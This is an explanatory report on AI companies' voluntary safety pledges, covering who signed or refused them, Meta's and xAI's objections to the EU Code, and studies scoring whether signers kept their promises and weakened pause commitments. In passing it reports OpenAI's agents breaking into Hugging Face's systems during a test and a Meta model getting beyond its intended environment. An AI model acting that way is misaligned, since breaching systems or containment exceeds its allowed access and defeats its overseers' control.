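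Once it launched Apple Intelligence, Apple might have qualified as a company with the resources to build frontier models or deploy them at scale. But it does not appear to have published guidelines for assessing severe risks from such models, so it would probably have had to write some before joining. PhoneArena gave no reason for Apple's absence in 2023, and Apple usually says little, so it is hard to tell whether it considered joining later.

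**Cohere** signed both government pledges and published a safety framework in 2025, so it had less to do to meet the safety criterion. Its ability to build frontier models is more doubtful, even under the Forum's wider definition, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would qualify. Dues and staff time would also be a bigger burden for Cohere than for Apple or Nvidia.

**xAI** was too new to join when the Forum began, but by the end of 2025 it had competitive models and a published framework that drew on the Forum's guidance. It would therefore have met the most visible membership criteria, although outsiders cannot check whether its internal reviews could delay a release. Musk's public quarrel with OpenAI is a possible reason for staying away. He later signed the 2026 accord alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but giving those companies confidential information about xAI's weaknesses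 would require more trust than signing the accord did.

**Nvidia** also looks eligible, since it has the resources to build large models and has published a safety framework. But it sells chips to Forum members and many of their competitors. Members might hesitate to share their secrets with Nvidia, and Nvidia might not want to appear close to one group of customers, though neither concern is on record.

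Nvidia announced its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The alliance develops and shares tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, counted more than 30 companies at the launch, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported more than 100 by October. Members include Mistral, Hugging Face and Microsoft, which also belongs to the Forum. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members of the alliance.

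Nvidia and Mistral were therefore willing to cooperate on safety in a group much larger than the Forum and more closely associated with open-source software. The alliance did not exist between 2023 and 2025, so this does not establish why they were outside the Forum in those years. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, linked the alliance's creation to debates in Washington over new rules for open and closed models, and said Nvidia wanted to "get ahead of the conversation".

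The alliance has a problem with sharing similar to the Forum's. Weatherford acknowledged that companies would ask whether sharing with competitors was in their interest. Keeping information secret will also be harder among more than 100 companies than among six. When asked why OpenAI was not a member, he said that several big companies had not signed, and that the Linux Foundation, which now runs the alliance, was still vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of others. He did not say whether OpenAI was in the queue.

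## What reasons have companies given for refusing?

No company seems to have said publicly why it stayed off the White House or Seoul lists or out of the Forum. The clearest explanations come from companies that could have signed similar texts but declined all or part of them. Meta refused the EU Code in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters and objected to its copyright rules. In 2023 the chief executive of Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, rejected Canada's voluntary AI code because he did not want the country to regulate AI.

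### What signing the EU Code offered

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), all of them must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

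The Code gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The Code contains 40 measures, five of them on copyright, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

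The EU Code gave signers a legal advantage that the White House and Seoul commitments did not. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators will focus on whether signers follow the Code and will presume good faith if a new signer needs time to carry out every measure. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties, but it must report its own measures to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and explain how they satisfy the AI Act. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signers could also expect smaller fines.

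The Code still affects companies that refuse to sign it. The Commission suggests that non-signers compare their own measures with those in the Code, so a company that thinks the Code goes too far may still have to explain where its measures fall short. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

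The signing process also made refusals easy to see. Any developer could sign by sending in a form. The Commission asked existing developers to do so before 1 August 2025 and then published the signatories' names. A large developer missing from the list after that date could not plausibly claim it hadn't been asked.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signers of the whole Code. Eight of them also appear on at least one of the three earlier lists: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta was the only member of the Forum that had signed no part of the Code. Aleph Alpha, a German developer that attended the Bletchley summit but joined neither government list, signed the whole Code, so its absence from the earlier lists may not reflect a dislike of voluntary promises.

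Unlike the two government pledges, the Code lets signers withdraw at any time, and the list has shrunk. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signers. By September, eight of them were no longer listed and one new company had joined. The eight were little-known firms such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and none was a major developer. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed firms that do not develop general-purpose models.

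### Meta's refusal

Meta objected to the Code months before the final text existed. In February 2025, days before the Paris summit, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, told an audience in Brussels that the draft went beyond the AI Act in ways that were "frankly, unworkable". According to Kroet (2025), in *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive*, he said Meta would not sign the draft "as it stands today". This left open the possibility that Meta would sign a revised version.

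On 18 July Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the final version either. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes his two main reasons, that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. He added that the Code would slow the development of frontier AI in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on the models. A longer version of his statement, in The Fly, also cites 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, that had asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation.

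His complaint about uncertainty conflicts with the Commission's main argument for signing, which is that the Code makes a developer's legal position clearer. Both may be partly right, because the Commission can say how it will enforce the Act, but a court could interpret the Act differently. The AI Office also plans to review the Code at least every two years, but a signer can decline an updated version or leave, so the risk of being bound by unwelcome new terms seems small.

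Industry lobbyists also objected that several commitments in a draft of the Code covered AI systems, meaning the products that companies build around models, whereas the Act's duties for these developers concern the models themselves. If the final text kept those commitments, a signer would be promising more than the law required. The drafters may have dealt with some of this before publication, though.

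Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the same text, so these objections do not explain why Meta refused. Copyright alone cannot explain it either, because Meta could have signed without the copyright chapter, much as xAI did two weeks later.

Meta's openly released weights are a more plausible reason for its refusal. Meta had let anyone download its Llama models, and in February Kaplan argued that an "open approach to AI" would help Europe compete. European regulators want developers to monitor models after release, which is hard when users run and alter their own copies. But refusing the Code does little to solve that problem, because the Commission expects to need more detail from non-signers, including about later modifications to their models. Mistral, which also publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the whole Code.

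Politics may also have played a part in Meta's refusal. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would work with Trump to push back on countries trying to rein in social media platforms. The Trump administration later accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, Bertuzzi reported. Kaplan announced the refusal four days before EU member states were due to consider approving the Code, when a public objection could influence them most. This evidence is circumstantial, and Google and Microsoft signed despite dealing with the same administration.

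### xAI's partial signature

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the first list of signers. Its post on X, quoted by Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, said that the company supported AI safety and would sign the chapter on it. Other parts of the Act and the Code, it said, were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions were clearly an over-reach.

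xAI's statement is more informative than Meta's because it separates the cost of safety measures from other costs. The company had already accepted the Seoul commitments, and the safety chapter covers much of the same ground. The copyright chapter was different. Under one measure, developers that collect training data from the web must identify and respect owners' instructions not to use their work. They must also refrain from training on pirated material, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. A developer that relies on huge quantities of web text might find these promises expensive, and rights holders could cite them in a lawsuit.

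xAI gave up part of the Code's legal advantage by signing only one chapter, because the Commission's simplified treatment covers only the chapters a company has signed. A developer that objected only to the five copyright measures could still rely on the Code for the other 35. xAI also left out the transparency chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act on both copyright and transparency. It did not reply when Reuters asked, outside business hours, whether it would sign those two chapters.

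### What refusal has meant for Meta

For the first year, refusing the Code probably did Meta little harm beyond bad publicity. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler gives 24 August. One set, on safety and security, went to developers including some of the most advanced. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients, so it is unclear whether Meta was among them. No fine against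 Meta under the rules for general-purpose AI has become public.

Signing has not protected companies from questions either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signers, how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their security in response. These requests followed widely publicised incidents. Meta had also disclosed a test in which a model got beyond its intended environment, but the newsletter does not mention any questions to Meta. The Commission may have contacted Meta privately, and the three companies' incidents may have differed in seriousness.

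In July 2026 Meta (2026) said it would sign a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers how companies mark and label AI-made images, sound, video and text. PPC Land (2026) points out that this does not contradict Meta's earlier refusal, because the 2025 Code governs the models and the 2026 code governs what they produce. Google also signed, and the Commission's first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations.

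The new code offered Meta familiar terms. Labelling became a legal duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Meta's revenue was $56.31 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so 3% of a year at that rate would be about $6.8 billion. The company had been developing labels since February 2024, which made the promise easier to keep. Meta evidently does not reject every EU code, although its announcement also warned against adding more regulatory complexity.

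The businesses that Kaplan cited got part of the delay they wanted. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models.

### Shopify and Canada's code

On 27 September 2023 Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI. It took effect immediately, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023). Cohere, OpenText, BlackBerry, Coveo and Ada were among the first to sign. Champagne intended the code as a stopgap while Parliament considered a binding law.

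Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, rejected the code the same morning. "We don't need more referees in Canada. We need more builders", he wrote on X, according to BetaKit's *AI regulation is coming but Tobi Lütke is not “EFRAID”*. He said that Canada should let other countries regulate, and he called the code a case of "EFRAID", a mocking acronym for exaggerated fear of AI that Meta AI scientist Yann LeCun had used.

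Lütke objected to the government setting any rules for AI, even voluntary ones, and did not criticise any particular term of the code. Signing would have lent support to a policy he opposed. According to The Logic, Shopify later made the economic argument more fully when it asked governments not to pass new AI laws because they add compliance costs.

Champagne replied that Lütke was free to decide that signing was not in Shopify's interest. The minister argued in an interview with Hemmadi (2023), *Champagne on Canada’s role in global AI policymaking, and Shopify CEO’s snub*, that signers would gain a competitive advantage because the code would give consumers confidence. He offered no evidence, and the benefit probably varies between companies. Cohere sells language models to businesses, which may ask how it tests them. Shopify mainly adds AI features to software for online shops, and its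 customers may care less about testing.

### When a public promise becomes a legal risk

Signing could also create a legal risk, though no company seems to have given this as a reason for refusing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken White House commitment as a deceptive business practice under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. By July 2023, the FTC had already said it would carefully watch generative AI companies' public statements.

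The agency can treat a broken promise as deception, even without a contract or a law about AI, if the promise is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test each of its main models, and some customers choose it partly for that reason. If the company then skips the tests without saying so, its promise becomes misleading. A rival that also skips outside tests but never promised them has not misled anyone about them. A company that signs a pledge and carelessly breaks it therefore runs a legal risk that it could have avoided by making no promise.

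A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague pledges, and companies may be reluctant to sign pledges precise enough to be useful to the public. But refusing to sign gives only limited protection, because the FTC can also act on promises in a company's advertising or safety policy.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The agency does not appear to have accused any of them of breaking a voluntary pledge, so the investigation is not yet evidence that signing creates liability in practice. A case over a broken pledge would give companies a much stronger reason to avoid precise promises.

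Companies may also refuse to avoid disclosing information. Industry lobbyists working on a draft of the EU Code objected to giving outside assessors open access to models after release, and proposed alternatives such as rewards for people who report flaws. Companies that signed the White House and Seoul commitments largely decide for themselves what to reveal, but the EU's AI Office can demand documents from any developer of general-purpose models and test its models, whether or not it signed the Code. A company that wants to keep its test results private therefore has more to gain from refusing a voluntary pledge than from refusing the EU Code.

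### Two pledges in the autumn of 2026

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, attracted a different set of companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names ten companies that signed it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven but names only four, so Stanciuc's list is the better guide.

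The table shows how eleven companies responded to these agreements and to the EU Code. The other Paris signers were Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A dash means only that the company did not sign.

| Company | EU Code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | – |
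| Microsoft | Signed | Chief executive attended, did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Founder attended, did not sign | – |
| Cohere | Signed | – | Signed |
| Mistral | Signed | – | Signed |
| Hugging Face | – | – | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Signed | – |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | – |
| Nvidia | – | Signed | – |

The accord mainly covers supervision within companies. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

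Companies that signed the Paris Call agreed to disclose known risks and plan how to shut down their models. Independent evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the announcement gave no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

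The biggest difference in content is therefore who sees the findings. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, while under the Paris Call some test results become public. Publication could have put off a company that wanted to keep its results private. That is a weak explanation for Google, which accepted the Seoul promises on transparency and signed the whole EU Code. It fits Meta slightly better because Meta refused the EU Code, but Meta also accepted the Seoul promises.

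The host seems to matter more. All six companies that signed in Washington are American, while six of the ten in Paris are based outside the United States. The American government did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Its absence may have discouraged American companies that wanted to stay close to the administration, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI still signed.

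There is no sign that Google was avoiding Macron. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, attended a lunch on AI at the G7 summit that Macron hosted in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). At the same lunch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum on standards for testing AI, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision to sign in November. Meta said in 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but it joined the EU's labelling code a year later.

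Mistral, Cohere and the other companies based outside the United States may not have signed the accord because they were not invited, since there is no evidence that the White House asked them. Microsoft and Amazon were both represented at the meeting, so the lack of an invitation cannot explain why they did not sign. About 50 people took part in the Paris discussions, but the reports do not show whether Google or Meta was represented. The Paris Call remains open to new supporters, so either company could still join.

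Neither Google nor Meta seems to have explained its absence from the Paris Call, and it would be premature to call either absence a refusal. Microsoft's case is clearer. Its chief executive left the White House without signing the accord. Microsoft does not appear to have given its reasons, but it signed in Paris six weeks later, so it evidently had no general objection to public safety promises.

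## Did companies that signed keep their promises?

Most signers kept some of their promises, but very few can show that they kept all of them. Wang and colleagues found that the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had published evidence of keeping, on average, 53% of their promises. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signers had published a safety framework, and only six of those set conditions for halting both development and deployment of a dangerous model. Four of those six companies have since weakened their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute.

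### How the White House signers scored

Wang and colleagues took each of their 30 indicators from the wording of the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Two members of the team separately scored all 16 companies, giving a point only if the company's own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described. They used material available by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

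The table shows the results. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out commitments that did not apply to a company's products.

| Company | Signed | In the Forum | Score | Score without commitments that did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83% | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80% | 77% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 77% | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73% | 73% |
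| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 67% | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 67% | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53% | 46% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50% | 42% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 47% | 30% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43% | 35% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 40% | 31% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 37% | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 37% | 27% |
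| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 37% | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13% | 13% |
| **Average** | | | **53%** | **49%** |

Eight of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, but Wang and colleagues still gave each of them all four points for labelling such content. Palantir also received three automatic points for protecting model weights, because the researchers did not know of any frontier model that it had developed. These automatic points inflated scores in the lower half of the table. Without them, the gap between the average Forum member and the average outsider grows from 34 percentage points to 40.

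The signers did best on promises that fit easily with selling a product. All 16 described what their models could do, and every company except Apple listed prohibited uses. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, which generally meant covering severe dangers such as weapons. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed their models for every risk on the White House's list. They were also the only ones with a known arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

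Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is surprising, because a company that offers such rewards has good reason to advertise them.

### Two averages and a puzzle about Adobe

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for that commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from three points that Palantir received automatically. The companies earned 11 of the 48 available points (22.9%) if Palantir gets full marks, and 8 of 48 (16.7%) if it gets zero. Palantir may have had no frontier weights to protect, and excluding it gives 8 of 45, or about 18%.

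The same automatic points help explain why the second round's average of 44.6% doesn't match the scores in the paper's text. Adobe's score of 36.7% in the text is correct, since its list of indicators contains 11 points out of 30, but Adobe would have needed 50% to produce that average if the other scores were right. The errors are in the scores for Palantir and Scale AI, which are both 36.7% in the text but 47% and 40% in the table used for the averages. Palantir's extra points are the three automatic ones. Scale AI's extra point is for sharing information with other companies, which the table awards but the appendix does not.

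The two scorers gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases (75.6%) before they discussed their disagreements. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic could therefore easily come from how the scorers judged a few cases, but its 21-point lead over Apple is too large to explain that way.

### Early signers, Forum members and Inflection

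The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices already matched the commitments better. The July signers also had slightly more time, but both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off. Forum members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

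These figures cannot show whether high scores go with early signing or with membership of the Forum, because the early signers and the Forum's members are almost the same companies. The first round consisted of the Forum's six current members and Inflection, and no company that signed later belongs to the Forum. Without Inflection, the first round's average rises to 74.4%, the same as the Forum's.

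Inflection is the only company that signed early and stayed outside the Forum. It scored 36.7%, below the second-round average. Signing early did not guarantee a high score, but Inflection is a single, unusual case. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. A company in that position might well stop publishing about its safety work.

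Inflection had also shown less than its 11 points suggest. Four were automatic points for labelling sound and images, and one was for belonging to a government-run consortium that all 16 companies had joined. It earned the other six for a small bug bounty, describing its model's abilities, limitations and forbidden uses, working on child protection, and giving its safety team the power to block malicious users. Google was the only other company to receive the point for empowering a safety team. Much of this evidence dated from 2023, before Inflection changed.

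Forum membership also raised scores directly, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence for two of the 30 indicators, which cover sharing information with other companies and having a forum that exchanges information about risks. Removing both indicators narrows the gap between members and outsiders only from about 34 points to about 30. Most of the gap therefore has another source, but this does not establish whether signing anything caused it.

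### What scoring by disclosure misses

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the sixth White House commitment required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company could red-team its models thoroughly, publish nothing about it and receive no points. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but scored zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Apple scored zero on the same indicator although it described both manual and automated red-teaming.

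Companies can also reasonably withhold some information, because publishing the details of how they protect their model weights could help a thief, and they may not be free to reveal what they have told a government. But every indicator for weight security had at least one company that met it publicly, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

Scoring by disclosure can also be too generous. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got a point for outside red-teaming because they had taken part in the red-teaming exercise at DEF CON in August 2023, a month before any of them signed. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They decided to credit a positive step even when a company's other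 conduct conflicted with it.

The choice of flagship models is also a problem. The researchers assessed Microsoft on Phi-4, its own small model, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's much more powerful models. And the July text had such a narrow scope that a company that signed in that round could have lost points for not reporting on its flagship even if the text didn't require it to report on any of its models.

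In an earlier check, in 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers what they had done, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and on public reporting. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their broad agreement makes the result more credible. Both relied heavily on information that companies volunteered. Anthropic publishes a page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each one, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same.

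### Missing and late reports

Since the end of 2024, the clearest lapses have involved the sixth commitment, to report publicly on new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's limits and safety tests. On 2 April Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it had not published one. OpenAI had also released Deep Research weeks before publishing its safety document.

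Neither case shows that the companies skipped testing. The White House text sets no deadline for the reports, so a company could argue that a late one still meets the commitment. But when a report comes out weeks after a model's release, people use the model in the meantime without that information.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). It had never signed the White House commitments, but the Seoul text that it did sign includes similar promises on disclosure. This is a case where a company's place on one list gave outsiders grounds for criticism that its absence from another would have denied them.

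Disclosure seems to have declined more widely. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025, and seven scored lower in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, and the other four fewer than 10 each. IBM and Writer, a developer of business software, improved. The share of companies that agreed to submit their own report fell from 74% to 30%.

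The index covers much more than safety, including the data and computing power used to build each model, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke a pledge. But the lower scores do suggest that a new study using Wang and colleagues' method would find less evidence that some companies kept their pledges than the original study found at the end of 2024.

### Who published a safety framework

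The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because they required every signer to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In March 2025 METR listed seven of the 20 signers as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. That left 11 companies, including xAI, whose framework was still a draft.

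By December 2025 the total had risen to 12. Nvidia had published a framework, and xAI had finished its own. The other six companies had still published nothing ten months after the deadline, and IBM and Samsung had not produced anything broader.

The Paris deadline may not have applied to companies that joined late, such as 01.AI and MiniMax, but it did apply to Inflection, Mistral, TII and Zhipu, even if they had no model close to the frontier. Of all the companies on the lists, these four most clearly broke a promise.

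At least two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu, were still in breach in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The institute attributed much of Z.ai's rating to Chinese regulation and criticised the company for leaving questions about extreme risks entirely to the government. No comparable update seems to exist for Inflection or TII.

xAI met its promise late. It published a draft in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that the company had missed that date too, citing the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The finished document was on METR's list by December.

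### What the frameworks contain

The signers had promised to publish a framework that contained thresholds and a commitment to stop. Soon after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) graded the original 16 signers on the whole commitment. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. METR's list shows that six of the 16 had published no suitable framework, so at least four companies must have published one that the Midas Project considered incomplete. The Midas Project named Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short, and described the risk thresholds as vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

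The grades are one campaign group's judgement, but METR's more neutral comparison gives a similar result. The table groups the Seoul signers by the three of METR's nine elements that are closest to the promise to stop.

| Seoul signers | Thresholds for dangerous abilities | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
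| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| IBM, Samsung | Narrower document | Narrower document | Narrower document |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, TII, Zhipu | No framework | No framework | No framework |

Only six of the 20 signers had written the central Seoul promise into their own rules in full. Five are large companies, and the sixth, G42, had help from METR.

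*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter test and gave much lower marks. It scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers work at SaferAI, which contributed to G42's framework, one of the 12.

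These percentages do not measure how much of the Seoul pledge each company kept. The pledge did not require companies to meet the standards of a nuclear power station, and many of the criteria, such as having an executive responsible only for risk, go beyond what it required. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored companies' documents, and a company's conduct could be better or worse than what it wrote.

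Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company had reached on each criterion and combined them. For example, if one company scored 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 20% and 60%, the combined score would be 70%. For the 12 companies' frameworks, the combined score was 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore have made much firmer promises by borrowing from their competitors.

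The frameworks were weakest in the areas that matter most for the promise to stop. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most described major steps like a pause in noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often did not say who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

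METR checked whether a company had included a rule about halting, while Stelling and colleagues checked whether an outsider could tell when the company would have to apply it, so a framework can pass the first check and still do badly on the second.

### Weaker pledges to pause

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks, which the Seoul text allows if they publish the change and their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification. Without a record of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision reflects something the company learned or a lowering of its standards.

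Anthropic, the highest scorer in several of these studies, made the most prominent change. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. METR lists a third major version in February 2026 and four updates since then. The February version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR's December 2025 comparison, which found every element in Anthropic's framework, used the older version.

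The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The index's reviewers argued that these changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. G42 and Microsoft, the other two companies with complete promises in December 2025, were not among the nine developers in the index, so nobody seems to have checked whether theirs are still in place.

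Some companies had made their pledges conditional from the start. Google said in its February 2025 framework, published just before the Paris summit, that its adoption of the protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

A serious argument for such conditions is that if a careful company stops and its rivals do not, the careful company loses its influence and the dangerous model arrives anyway. A conditional promise may also be more honest than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure. The counter-argument is that the promise was supposed to withstand competition, and that if every leading company waits for the others, none of them ever has to stop. The Seoul commitment makes no exception for competition.

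Measuring risk relative to competitors can also let safety standards slip without any company breaking a promise. Suppose the most dangerous model on the market scores 40 on a hypothetical scale of harmful ability, and experts consider 50 intolerable. Each company promises to release only models that score at most 5 points more than the most dangerous one already available. One company releases a model that scores 45, a rival releases one that scores 50, and the first company then releases one that scores 55. Both companies have kept their promises, but the market has passed the limit. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors.

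The leading companies have begun to discuss a joint pause instead of promising to stop on their own. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. The companies had not defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

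The institute gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. Meta rose from a D to a D+, partly because it had published a more detailed framework, while xAI fell from a D to an F. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI that tied release decisions to breaches of its thresholds, although METR had found conditions for halting deployment in an earlier version of xAI's framework. Both findings could be right if xAI has a rule about halting deployment but no process for applying it.

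Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a good reason to treat the grades with caution, but it casts less doubt on whether the pledges changed, since anyone can compare the published versions.

Axios carried a reply from only one company, Mistral, which said that the index penalised developers of open models. Mistral argued that businesses using its models can decide how to adapt them and add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies that decide in private what is safe. This is a fair objection to some of the index's criteria, but it does not explain Mistral's missing framework, because Meta had also released its models' weights and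 still published a framework before the Paris deadline. The four companies accused of weakening their pledges do not appear to have answered the index in public, though all of them completed the institute's survey.

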